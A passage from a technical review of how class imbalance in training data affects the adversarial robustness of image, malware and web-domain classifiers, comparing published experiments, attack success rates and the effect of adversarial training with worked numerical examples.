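Most evidence on balanced training data comes from images with more than two classes, especially CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that accuracy differed clearly between these classes, with and without an attack. One ordinary network was 92.9% accurate overall but only 83.7% on cats.

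They then tested whether the network design caused the differences. For each network, they measured how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average, and compared these patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between any two designs was above 0.93. It stayed above 0.97 when they changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the penalty on large weights. This suggests that the differences come from the data. However, these comparisons used accuracy without an attack, and the weakest class was cats under attack but dogs under most natural corruptions, such as frost.

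In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) ran five attacks on networks with four different defences. Automobiles had the highest robust accuracy and cats the lowest in all twenty combinations. Under PGD, a network with standard adversarial training correctly classified 71.6% of automobiles and 25.3% of cats, though this training tends to widen such gaps.

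The choice of attack changed the size of the gap much more than it changed which classes were the most and least robust. For the same defence, the gap was 46 points under PGD, 40 under one-step FGSM and 19 under a transfer attack. Tian and colleagues also rescaled the network's scores before computing the gradient, which helps PGD when several classes have similar scores. Against one defence, this lowered measured robust accuracy from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer, but only from 79.3% to 71.8% for automobiles. Ordinary PGD had evidently missed many more successful attacks on deer than on automobiles.

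Newer work mostly agrees on which classes are most and least robust. Shah and colleagues computed a guaranteed minimum level of robustness for each class in 17 CIFAR-10 models, without running attacks. Cats scored lowest in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Automobiles scored highest in ten, horses in five and trucks in two. They attribute the pattern to the images because it recurs across training methods, but all the models were trained to resist attacks and many date from 2019 to 2021. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still divides CIFAR-10 into five easy classes (aeroplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks) and five hard ones (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs).

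The middle of the ranking is less settled. Frogs are in the hard group there, although their robust accuracy under PGD was above average in the standard network that Tian and colleagues tested. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) even found a different weakest class. Averaged over several networks, deer were classified correctly least often under PGD, while images from other classes were most often misclassified as cats.

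Medi and colleagues suggest that cat images vary so much that an attacker can reach the region labelled "cat" from almost anywhere. Attacks into the wide class in the two-curve example likewise succeed more often than attacks out of it. In a ten-class task, a class can be easy both to enter and to leave, because the neighbours from which attacks enter it may differ from those that attacks on it reach. With two classes, every attack into one is an attack out of the other, so if one class is easy to enter, the other is vulnerable.

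### Closeness belongs to a pair of classes

Benz et al. and Tian et al. both attribute much of the cat class's weakness to its similarity to dogs. Tian et al. tested this by removing dogs from the training set and retraining the model. Of 200 cat images that an attack had previously caused to be misclassified as dogs, 119 now resisted the attack, while the rest could still be misclassified as some other class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also shows that some CIFAR-10 classes are much closer in meaning than others.

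Classes can also look similar because of their backgrounds. When Tian and colleagues gave several MNIST digits the same coloured background, attacks mainly confused digits that shared a background. They also placed the cats in the CIFAR-10 test images on a plain white background, which raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 40.3%, while accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%.

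In a ten-class task, closeness can make cats weaker than automobiles because the two classes have different nearest neighbours. If cats and dogs are the only classes, each is the other's nearest neighbour, so closeness makes both easier to attack. This raises the overall success rate but does not explain why one direction should be easier than the other. Benz and colleagues also observed that confusion tends to be symmetrical, with cats mistaken for dogs about as often as dogs for cats.

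*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a model with three classes, each of which has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. A feature shared by cats and dogs, for example, helps a classifier rule out trucks. If cats and dogs are the only classes, that feature is useless, and the classifier has to rely on features they do not share.

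In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate two-class network on each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with equal numbers of images from each class. For every correctly classified test image, they searched along the gradient for the smallest change that flipped the network's answer. The table gives results for five of the pairs, with the size of the change measured as a Euclidean distance on pixel values between 0 and 1.

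| Pair | Accuracy before attack | Attack success | Mean size of successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 82.6% | 99.8% | 0.35 |
| Bird–cat | 85.2% | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Cat–truck | 95.1% | 78.1% | 0.72 |
| Cat–ship | 96.1% | 92.0% | 1.29 |
| Frog–ship | 97.1% | 69.8% | 1.42 |

The average change needed for cats and ships was almost four times that for cats and dogs. If a class is vulnerable in a ten-class experiment, we can therefore infer little about its vulnerability in a two-class task unless we know the second class.

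Sutton and colleagues pooled the two classes of each pair, so their figures measure how close the classes are but not which class was easier to flip to the other. The averages also leave out images that the attack failed to flip, including 30% of the images for frogs and ships. The attack searched only one gradient direction per image, up to a distance of 5, so some of those images may have been vulnerable in another direction.

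### What a balanced control has to show

An experiment on class imbalance needs a control model trained on the same two classes at 50/50, with the same total number of examples and the same settings, and attacked in both directions. If attacks on the control already succeed more often in one direction, only the change from that gap can count as an effect of the class ratio.

The wide and narrow curves show how much this matters. The next table gives the smaller class's attack success rate minus the larger class's, with a budget of 1 and the best threshold for each ratio. In the 50/50 row, "smaller" means the class that becomes the minority at 20/80.

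| Training ratio | Wide class is smaller | Narrow class is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | −5 points | +5 points |
| 20/80 | +11 points | +25 points |
| Change | +16 points | +20 points |

A study that trained only at 20/80 could report a gap of 11 or 25 points, depending on which class was the minority. Comparing each result with the control brings the two estimates much closer together. Researchers can also check the cause by swapping which class is the minority. If the gap follows the minority label, that suggests the ratio is responsible, but if it stays with the same class, the cause is more likely to be the data.

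Equal attack success rates in the control do not show that classes are equally vulnerable if the attack has stalled on one class or reached 100% on both. Experimenters can check for these problems by using several perturbation budgets, random restarts and a second kind of attack, or by comparing the smallest successful changes in each class. They also need enough correctly classified inputs in each class. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) warns that a low success rate on a class that is rare, or that the model hardly recognises even without an attack, does not establish robustness. It also found no ranking of classes that held across all its datasets and models, so each dataset and model needs its own control.

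Training settings also need to stay fixed across class ratios. Kernel settings alone moved the gap between 1s and 2s by tens of points, so retuning the classifier for each ratio could create a difference that looks like an effect of imbalance. A balanced control for Spambase would keep all 1,813 spam messages and draw the same number of legitimate ones. If legitimate mail were still easier to attack by 20 points or more, the original ratio could not be the cause.

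## Experiments that change the class ratio of the training set

Two research groups trained two-class detectors at several class ratios and attacked each version. Both found the minority class easier to attack when the training set was more imbalanced. Alecci and colleagues created the imbalance by removing minority-class photographs and attacked both classes, so their results can show whether imbalance shifts vulnerability from one class to the other or weakens the whole classifier. Chernikova and Oprea created it by adding benign web domains and attacked only the malicious class, but they covered a much wider range of ratios.

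### Three image tasks at four ratios

Alecci and colleagues set up three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates, checked the rest by hand and kept 5,000 images per class. Of these, 3,500 were for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They then threw out minority images at random and kept every majority image:

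| Training ratio | Minority images | Majority images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| 40/60 | 2,334 | 3,500 | 5,834 |
| 30/70 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| 20/80 | 875 | 3,500 | 4,375 |

Bikes, cats and men were always the minority classes. Each of the three tasks had 24 models, one for each combination of two image sources, four ratios and three network designs (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11), for a total of 72.

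Imbalance did little harm to ordinary performance on the easier tasks. Networks trained on Bing images of bikes and motorbikes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 at every ratio. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and its maximum is 1. The ratio mattered more for telling men and women apart, which was a harder task. On Google images, AlexNet's score fell from 0.86 at 50/50 to 0.82 at 20/80, and ResNet18's fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

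Each of the 24 models for a task served in turn as the surrogate. For every attack, the experimenters looked for the strength that fooled the surrogate most often while keeping the altered images recognisable. They required an average structural similarity of at least 0.4, where identical images score 1. They then made 300 altered images, 150 from each class, and tested them on all 24 models as victims. Seven attacks gave 12,096 combinations of attack, surrogate and victim. Six simple image changes that need no surrogate, such as blurring or covering part of the picture with a black square, added 864.

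The paper gives results for each class in the task with men and women, using TIFGSM, a variant of FGSM designed to transfer between models. TIFGSM was more effective than the other attacks in most cases. When the victim was trained at 20/80, attacks on images of men worked whatever the surrogate's training ratio. They became harder as the victim's ratio approached 50/50. The pattern was reversed for images of women, and it was extremely difficult to make a 20/80 victim label a woman as a man.

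A boundary that moves towards the minority class would explain both why men became easier to attack and why women became harder. A general loss of quality could explain only the change for men. The 20/80 classifiers did have lower F1 scores on this task, and Alecci and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that classifiers with lower F1 scores were easier to attack.

The way they counted success may have skewed the results. They attacked only images that "the model" had classified correctly, but they made each set of altered images with one surrogate and tested it on 24 victims, so "the model" could mean the surrogate or the victim. If it meant the surrogate, a victim would have misclassified some images even before they were altered, and those would have counted as successful attacks. A 20/80 victim makes more of its ordinary mistakes on men, which would raise the success rate for men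 and lower it for women. Most F1 scores on this task were around 0.9, so these mistakes are probably too few to explain such a strong contrast.

The study also found that when the training set was 20% cats and 80% dogs, images of dogs tended to need larger perturbations than images of cats. Alecci and colleagues recommend that attackers tune the perturbation strength separately for each class. However, this comparison covers only the 20/80 ratio. Dogs might have needed larger perturbations at 50/50 too, just as handwritten 2s needed larger perturbations than 1s in Han and Rubinstein's experiments.

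### When surrogate and victim have different ratios

An attacker who trains a surrogate has to pick a class ratio, usually without knowing the victim's. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) puts malware at about 10% of all Android apps, though the share varies widely between app markets, and notes that researchers choose their own training proportions. The surrogate's ratio is therefore likely to differ from the victim's, even when both are trained for the same task.

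Alecci and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in class ratio might severely reduce an attack's success, but their results suggest that other factors matter more. Attacks on men worked against 20/80 victims from surrogates with all four ratios, only one of which matched. They also sort their tests into eight cases, according to whether the surrogate and victim share an image source, a network design and a class ratio. Attacks did best in the four cases with a shared design, including the two where the ratios differed, and barely worked when the designs differed.

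The grid of models can isolate the effect of a mismatch in class ratio between surrogate and victim. It pairs each victim with one surrogate that has the same source, design and ratio, and with three that differ only in ratio. Comparing the matched and mismatched pairs gives each victim ratio the same weight in both groups, which separates the effect of mismatch from that of the victim's own imbalance. The comparison must be made separately for each class, because in a set of 150 men and 150 women, a rise in attack success in one direction can cancel a fall in the other.

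In the two-curve example, the surrogate's class ratio made no difference as long as the attacker used the whole perturbation budget. The image experiment did not fix the budget this way, because the attack's strength was tuned on the surrogate. A surrogate trained at 20/80 is easy to fool on one class and hard to fool on the other, so the best attack strength for it may differ from the best for a balanced surrogate. This could account for part of any mismatch effect.

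The surrogate's ratio can also matter because a surrogate needs enough examples of both classes to learn anything useful. *VTarbel* (2025) studies an attack on a system in which several parties each hold part of every input and share one classifier. The attacker first chooses some inputs as a preparation set, which it uses to train a surrogate and a copy of the system's anomaly detector. In one test, it chose them from a pool of 1,000 images of two CIFAR-10 classes, mixed at different ratios. The normal version of the attack uses clustering to keep the preparation set balanced, and it remained effective as the pool became more unequal. A version that chose inputs at random had almost no success once the imbalance passed 1:5. This failure came from the attacker's own data, although the test does not separate the effect of a poor surrogate from that of a poor copy of the anomaly detector.

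### Malicious domains at ratios up to 1:50

Chernikova and Oprea put 1,230 malicious domains in every training set and added between 1,230 and 61,500 benign ones, giving malicious-to-benign ratios of 1:1, 1:5, 1:15, 1:25 and 1:50. The detector was a small neural network, and the attack altered malicious domains within a limited Euclidean distance to make them look benign.

To compare the five detectors, they attacked 62 test domains that all five had classified correctly. At a fixed distance, the attack succeeded more often as the imbalance grew. At a distance of 20, it succeeded on all 62 domains against every detector except the one trained at a 1:1 ratio. In a separate test on the 412 malicious domains that the balanced detector had caught, the same attack at that distance still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Shorter distances are more informative because almost every attack succeeds at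 20.

A second form of the attack penalises large changes instead of setting a fixed limit. It was weaker overall, with 79% success against the balanced detector at distance 20, but it also worked best at 1:50. The researchers searched for the best penalty setting at each ratio, so a badly chosen setting is unlikely to have produced the trend.

If all 62 shared domains were among the 412 that the balanced detector caught, then the remaining 350 escaped at least one of the other four detectors. That many ordinary misses would be consistent with a decision boundary that had moved towards the malicious class.

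Comparing detectors only on the domains they all catch also exaggerates how much safer the balanced detector is on everything it detects, because domains that even the most biased detector catches lie far from the balanced detector's threshold. In the two-curve example with a budget of 1, attacks on a balanced classifier succeed for 14% of the minority inputs it gets right, but for only 0.6% of those that a 1:50 classifier also gets right. The 1:50 classifier's rate is 40% either way, so using the shared inputs widens the difference between the two classifiers from 26 points to 39.

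Chernikova and Oprea suggest two reasons for the trend. Detectors that perform worse may be easier to attack, and a detector trained mostly on benign domains may lean towards the benign label, which the attacker wants.

Their figures on ordinary performance help separate these reasons. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious domain gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It rose from 89% at 1:1 to 93% at 1:25, then fell to 83% at 1:50. They think the extra benign data helped at first and that the benign class then began to dominate. Since performance improved between 1:1 and 1:25, weaker detectors cannot explain greater vulnerability over that range. At 1:50 both reasons could apply. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the drop there means that the detector ranked the domains less well, whether or not the boundary also shifted.

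The transfer results point the same way. The researchers computed attacks on the neural network and submitted them to four other models, with these success rates:

| Ratio | Original network | Logistic regression | Random forest | Larger two-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 100% | 40% | 51.7% | 57.6% | 42.3% |
| 1:5 | 93.3% | 66.5% | 82.9% | 73.6% | 58.6% |
| 1:15 | 99% | 60.9% | 90.2% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
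| 1:25 | 100% | 47.6% | 68.8% | 51.4% | 45.3% |
| 1:50 | 100% | 98.2% | 94.8% | 96% | 97.1% |

The paper describes transfer as increasing with the imbalance. Transfer is highest at 1:50 for all four victims, but it falls for all four between 1:15 and 1:25. If the boundary moved a little further at each step, transfer should rise more steadily. The rates are low at 1:25, where AUC is best, and jump at 1:50, where AUC is worst, so the quality of the detectors seems to matter a good deal.

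The column for the original network does not fit the simpler explanation well. It shows 100% success at 1:1 and the lowest rate at 1:5, whereas in the test on 62 domains, 1:1 was the only ratio below 100%. The rates are so close to 100% that the order of the ratios means little.

### What the two designs leave open

Removing images of men changes the class ratio but also leaves fewer examples to train on. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by adding a small balanced training set. The image study did not include the equivalent, a network trained on 875 men and 875 women. If attacks on men worked as well against that network as against one trained on 875 men and 3,500 women, the shortage of images of men would be a more likely cause than the ratio.

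The domain study avoids this problem by keeping the number of malicious examples fixed, but its whole training set grows from 2,460 domains to 62,730. The reported training schedule is 75 passes through the data in batches of 32. If the researchers kept that schedule at every ratio, the 1:50 network received about 25 times as many weight updates as the balanced one. More data and longer training could change a network's vulnerability even if the class ratio had no effect.

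Men were the minority in every unbalanced training set, so nobody knows whether the effect would be as large if women were the minority. The choice of minority class mattered in the earlier example with one wide and one narrow class, where moving from 50/50 to 20/80 changed the gap by 16 or 20 points, depending on which class was smaller. Swapping the classes in all three image tasks would require 54 new models, since the 18 balanced ones could be reused.

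In the domain experiment, the researchers only tried to make malicious domains look benign. They could also have tried to make the 500 benign domains they had set aside for testing look malicious, which would have helped show whether the detector was becoming biased towards the benign label or getting worse overall.

The same paper includes a second detector, for botnet traffic, against which the attack reached 99% success at a distance of 16. The researchers trained that detector on 3,869 malicious and 194,259 benign examples, a ratio of about 1:50, but did not retrain it at other ratios.

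### Android malware: changing the mix in each training batch

An older experiment changed the ratio without changing the stock of malware. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 benign Android apps and 5,560 malicious ones. Their networks learned from batches of 1,000 apps, and they set the share of malware in each batch anywhere from 10% to 50%. The ordinary errors of their main design, with two layers of 200 neurons, moved much as a shifting boundary would predict:

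| Malware in each batch | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 4.0% |

They then attacked malware that the networks had detected. The attack could add up to 20 features to an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, but could not remove any, so that the app would keep working. Success rates ranged from 50% to 84% across the networks and were generally lower for networks trained on a higher share of malware. This agrees with the domain study, which used quite different data.

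One of the exceptions to this trend was a small network with two layers of 10 neurons. Without an attack, it missed 16.4% of malware when trained on 30% malware and 7.3% when trained on 50%, as expected, but its attack success rates did not follow the trend. Perhaps differences between training runs were large enough to hide a modest effect. The number of batches may also have varied, because training continued until every malicious app had appeared at least once, which takes longer when each batch contains few of them.

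*Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes results on the same dataset in which the attack success rate ranged only from 63% to 69% depending on the malware ratio. Differences between network designs could easily obscure an effect of six percentage points.

Grosse and colleagues deliberately left out the opposite attack, making a benign app look malicious. They assumed that an app's developer would be the one to alter it, and an honest developer has no reason to do this. The omission is sensible for judging the threat, but it leaves the same gap as in the domain study, because nobody measured whether benign apps became harder to attack when the training set contained less malware.

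### Follow-up studies that average over the classes

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) repeated the image experiment with victim models trained on attacked images. They kept the same three tasks, four class ratios and minority classes. Using nine defensive training methods and one ordinary one, they produced 240 kinds of victim model per task and ran about 130,000 tests in total.

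The results, including those in the appendix, are divided by task, attack, training method and type of mismatch, but not by class. An average success rate of 50% could therefore mean that half the men and half the women were misclassified, or all of the men and none of the women. With a breakdown by class, so many models could have provided the best available evidence on class ratio.

The study does contain some indirect evidence on ratio mismatch. In 20.5% of the comparisons, defensive training made the victim easier to attack than an ordinary model. Marchiori and colleagues report how these failures were spread over the eight cases, and emphasise that most of them occurred where surrogate and victim differed. Those cases also contain most of the tests. The next table sets the share of failures beside the share of tests that the grid of models implies, combining the two image sources:

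| Surrogate and victim | Share of tests | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, same ratio | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Same design, different ratio | 25.0% | 14.9% |
| Different design, same ratio | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| Different design, different ratio | 50.0% | 60.7% |

Pairs with different class ratios make up 75% of the tests and 75.6% of the failures, so a mismatch in ratio hardly changed the risk. A mismatch in design raised it, since pairs with different designs make up 66.7% of the tests but 81.3% of the failures. Different ratios went with somewhat more failures among pairs with the same design, but not among pairs with different designs. Almost three quarters of the failures involved attacks that initially succeeded less than 20% of the time, and at such low rates a handful of images can turn an improvement into a deterioration.

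Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the method to deepfake detection. They kept the classes balanced, which left four of the eight cases, so the study does not test the effect of class ratio. Against five detectors, PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time when surrogate and victim were the same model and 89.8% when their designs differed. Different designs reduced success much less than in the image tasks, so the near failure of transfer in those tasks may not generalise.

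On faces from a second dataset, the PGD rates were 65.1% with the same model and 66.7% with different ones. These figures count every attacked image that the detector got wrong, including any it had already got wrong. The detectors' AUC on that dataset was only 79.8% without an attack, so ordinary mistakes must account for part of the total. Serrano and colleagues also found that training on PGD images as a defence cut the average success of their three attacks from 85.7% to 20.2% in the white-box case, but raised it from 53% to 58.4% on the second dataset.

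The benchmark gives one rate for real and fake faces together. Carlini and Farid found that it was much easier to make generated images pass as real than to make real images pass as generated, even with equal numbers of each in training. A combined rate could therefore hide a large gap between the two.

### Where class size is a poor guide

Some studies attack a model trained on one unequal dataset and compare its classes. Without a balanced control they cannot measure the effect of the ratio, but they do show that other differences can outweigh class size. *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* reports results for photographs of cassava plants, where the attacker covers part of the image with a specially designed patch:

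| Class | Share of images | Accuracy before attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic disease | 61% | 96.4% | 13.6% |
| Healthy | 12% | 63.1% | 89.8% |
| Green mottle | 11% | 68.5% | 61.0% |
| Brown streak disease | 10% | 70.6% | 47.9% |
| Bacterial blight | 5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |

The largest class is by far the safest, which is consistent with imbalance protecting the majority. Among the other four classes, size has little to do with vulnerability. Healthy plants are the second largest class and the easiest to attack, while the smallest class, bacterial blight, is the third most vulnerable, 1.5 points behind green mottle. Similarly, Han and Rubinstein found that legitimate email, the larger class in their data, was easier to attack than spam at six of seven classifier settings.

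In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted attacks from image classification to imbalanced fraud data and reached a success rate of 100%. The rate could not have been higher against a detector trained on balanced data, though the attacker might have needed to make larger changes.

Other researchers correct the imbalance before they attack. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) repeats examples from the smaller classes and also gives those classes more weight in training. Robustness figures from models like these reflect the corrected training set and are little evidence of how the original proportions would have affected robustness.

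Backdoor attacks are a different threat from evasion attacks, so results on them are not further support. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model responds to a hidden trigger. *RPP* (2026) took images from minority classes, added a trigger and relabelled them as the majority class. The attack succeeded more often as the imbalance grew, with the number of altered images held fixed. The same number of altered images makes up a larger share of a smaller class, so this could happen even if imbalance had no effect on ordinary evasion attacks.

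*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) reports a case that runs against the usual direction. The researchers computed a single perturbation and added it to every image. Their skin-lesion training set had 7,000 images in seven classes, and 4,689 of the images were ordinary moles. Against their main network, the perturbation pushed most images into two rare classes, with 229 and 76 training images, rather than into the largest class, as might be expected if the classifier leaned towards it. However, the researchers had repeated images of the rarer classes during training, so the network did not learn from the original proportions. A network of another design put most of the perturbed images in a third class, which had 764 training images.

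The same study includes a balanced two-class task, classifying chest X-rays as pneumonia or normal, with 900 training images of each. The perturbation changed about half of the predictions of two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19, by pushing nearly all the images into one class. When the perturbation's Euclidean norm was limited, VGG16 labelled most X-rays as pneumonia and VGG19 labelled most as normal. When the change to each pixel was limited instead, both networks labelled most as normal.

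The overall success rate was therefore near 50% even though the attack worked on almost every image of one class and almost none of the other. The vulnerable class changed with the network and the distance measure. A universal perturbation cannot adapt to each image, and an attack that can might succeed against both classes. Even so, a class gap at 20/80 from a single network and a single attack would be weak evidence about the effect of the class ratio, because gaps nearly as large as possible can arise at 50/50.

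## How adversarial training changes the class gap

Adversarial training is a standard defence against evasion attacks. Each training step perturbs the inputs, within a perturbation budget, to make the current model misclassify them, then updates the model to label the perturbed inputs correctly. The usual aim is to minimise average error under attack. That average can fall even if error rises for one class, provided the improvement in the other class outweighs it.

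### The robust threshold in the two-curve example

Take the two curves centred at −2 and +2 with a class ratio of 20/80. An attack with a budget of 1 lowers every minority score by 1 and raises every majority score by 1. Adversarial training with that budget therefore has to separate curves centred at −1 and +1. The best threshold is where the weighted curves have the same height:

0.8 × e^(−(t+1)²/2) = 0.2 × e^(−(t−1)²/2)

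Taking logarithms gives

ln 4 = [(t+1)² − (t−1)²] / 2 = 2t

so t = 0.69. Ordinary training gave ln 4 = 4t and a threshold of 0.35. Halving the distance between the curves has doubled the shift towards the minority class.

The classifier now labels Φ(2 − 0.69) = 90.4% of minority inputs correctly before an attack and Φ(1 − 0.69) = 62.1% after it, so the attack success rate is 1 − 62.1/90.4, or 31%.

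| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Minority correct, before / after attack | 95.1% / 74.3% | 90.4% / 62.1% |
| Minority attack success | 22% | 31% |
| Majority correct, before / after attack | 99.1% / 91.1% | 99.6% / 95.5% |
| Majority attack success | 8% | 4% |
| Average robust accuracy, weighted 20/80 | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Average robust accuracy, weighted equally | 82.7% | 78.8% |

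The majority class gains 4.4 points of robust accuracy and the minority class loses 12.3. Because the majority class has four times the weight, the average still rises by about one point.

At a class ratio of 1:50, adversarial training moves the threshold from 0.98 to 1.96. Attack success on the minority class rises from 40% to 67%, even though average robust accuracy improves from 96.7% to 98.2%. With equal class counts, the threshold stays at 0 and adversarial training changes nothing.

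If a classifier has only one feature, adversarial training can only move its threshold. A classifier with many features can also learn to stop relying on the ones an attacker can easily change, and most of the benefit of adversarial training comes from this.

### Two effects on clean accuracy

Hu and colleagues separate these two effects in a theorem about clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs. As before, they assume normal classes with a shared covariance, and they add a linear classifier and unlimited data. They then compare the classifier with the lowest average error on clean inputs with the one that has the lowest average error under attack. If there are R majority examples for each minority example, the clean errors are:

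| | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Φ(−a + ln R / r) | Φ(−a − ln R / r) |
| Robust classifier | Φ(−b + ln R / s) | Φ(−b − ln R / s) |

Here a is half the distance between the two classes' average scores for the ordinary classifier, in standard deviations, and b is the same quantity for the robust classifier. The quantities r and s are the lengths (norms) of the weight vectors before rescaling. The length r is also the full distance between the average scores without an attack, and s is the distance that remains under attack.

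First, b is smaller than a whenever the robust classifier points in a different direction from the ordinary one, which raises the clean error of both classes. Second, s is always smaller than r, which makes the imbalance term larger, raising the minority error and lowering the majority error. This second effect disappears when R is 1, because ln R is then zero.

Together, the two effects mean that adversarial training always widens the gap in clean accuracy if the classes are unequal. The widening grows with R as long as the robust classifier gets at least half of the minority class right. In the two-curve example, where a and b are both 2, r is 4 and s is 2, the clean gap grows from 4 to 9 points at 20/80 and from 15 to 48 points at 1:50.

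### Why clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success can disagree

Hu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 52 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Four are strong, with class means of ±1, and 48 are weak, with class means of ±0.5. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.75, which is enough to flip the sign of a weak feature's mean but not a strong one's. The robust classifier therefore ignores the weak features. When the majority class is about 7.4 times as large as the minority class, the robust classifier mislabels half of the minority class even without an attack, whereas the ordinary classifier mislabels less than 0.1% of either class.

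They calculate only clean errors for this example, but the same classifiers also determine what happens under attack:

| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minority correct before attack | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Minority correct after attack | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Minority attack success | 93% | 87% |
| Majority correct before attack | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Majority correct after attack | 15.9% | 99.4% |
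| Majority attack success | 84% | 1% |

Adversarial training halves clean accuracy on the minority class and leaves its robust accuracy unchanged. Attacks on this class succeed slightly less often, but only because the classifier gets half of the class wrong even without an attack. The majority class gets all the benefit of the defence.

Most of the minority class's loss comes from the imbalance. If the classes had equal numbers of training examples, a model that ignored the weak features would have a clean error of only 2.3% on each class.

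Researchers often use "robustness hurts fairness" to describe a result about any one of these measures. Hu and colleagues' theorem is about clean accuracy, and they state that they do not study the gap in robust accuracy. Their result does not imply that attacks on the minority class must succeed more often, although they do in the two-curve example.

### Tests on images and heavy-tailed data

Hu and colleagues also trained two-class image classifiers at ratios from 1:1 to 1:10. They kept the majority images fixed and removed minority ones. For one task they grouped ImageNet photographs into cars and edible fruit, with 10,000 training images in the majority class. These are the clean accuracies with ordinary training and with the largest of three maximum-norm training budgets:

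| Class ratio | Ordinary training, minority / majority | Adversarial training, minority / majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 99% / 99% | 92% / 93% |
| 1:2 | 98% / 100% | 87% / 96% |
| 1:5 | 97% / 100% | 74% / 99% |
| 1:10 | 95% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

Even with the smallest budget, minority accuracy at 1:10 was only 79%. The pattern matches the theorem, even though these were deep networks, not linear classifiers. Both kinds of training used the same images, so a shortage of minority images alone cannot explain the difference. The shortage could contribute if adversarial training needs more examples to work well.

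The cat-versus-dog task gave a different result. At a class ratio of 1:2, adversarial training with the largest budget cut minority accuracy from 33% to zero. At 1:10, the ordinary network already labelled almost everything as the majority class, so adversarial training could hardly widen the gap.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to heavy tails. After rescaling, they found that 52% of the images in each class lay beyond a set distance from the class average, compared with 13% and 16% for the two classes of handwritten digits. However, the overlap between cats and dogs may explain much of the result. Their simple network was only about 73% accurate on the balanced data, and two normal curves with enough overlap to give that accuracy would give a minority accuracy of about 9% at a 1:10 imbalance, without heavy tails. The network's design mattered too, since a deeper network raised minority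 accuracy at 1:10 from zero to 23%.

Heavy tails can reverse the theorem's conclusion. Hu and colleagues prove that, for Cauchy curves that are far enough apart, adversarial training lowers the minority error and raises the majority error. Suppose the curves have a scale of 1 and centres at −10 and +10, with a class ratio of 20/80. The best threshold is about 3.4 after ordinary training and 1.7 after adversarial training with a budget of 5. Far from their centres, the relative heights of Cauchy curves depend on the ratio of the distances to the two centres, so the threshold stays at about the same fraction of the way from the middle to the minority centre. Attacks during training effectively bring that centre closer to the middle, and the threshold moves with it.

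### Equal counts but unequal spreads

Adversarial training can also widen a gap between classes of equal size. Xu and colleagues prove that, in their model of two normally distributed classes with unequal spreads, adversarial training moves the decision boundary towards the wide class, which increases that class's clean error and reduces the narrow class's.

In the earlier example with a wide and a narrow curve, training with a budget of 1 moves the centres to ±1 and the best threshold from −0.25 to 0.09, towards the wide class.

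| | Wide class, ordinary → adversarial | Narrow class, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 6.7% → 10.1% | 4.0% → 1.8% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.8% → 72.9% | 77.3% → 86.1% |
| Attack success | 14.5% → 18.9% | 19.4% → 12.2% |

Adversarial training has reversed which class is more vulnerable, so attacks now succeed more often on the wide class than on the narrow one. With the class centres closer together, a threshold that correctly classified the wide class's tail would misclassify too many narrow-class inputs.

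Xu and colleagues then measured clean and robust error on the balanced CIFAR-10 images. They used PGD with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary → adversarial | Robust error, ordinary → adversarial | Attack success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% | 73% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 100% → 66.4% | 54% |
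| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 100% → 40.8% | 37% |
| Automobile | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% | 30% |

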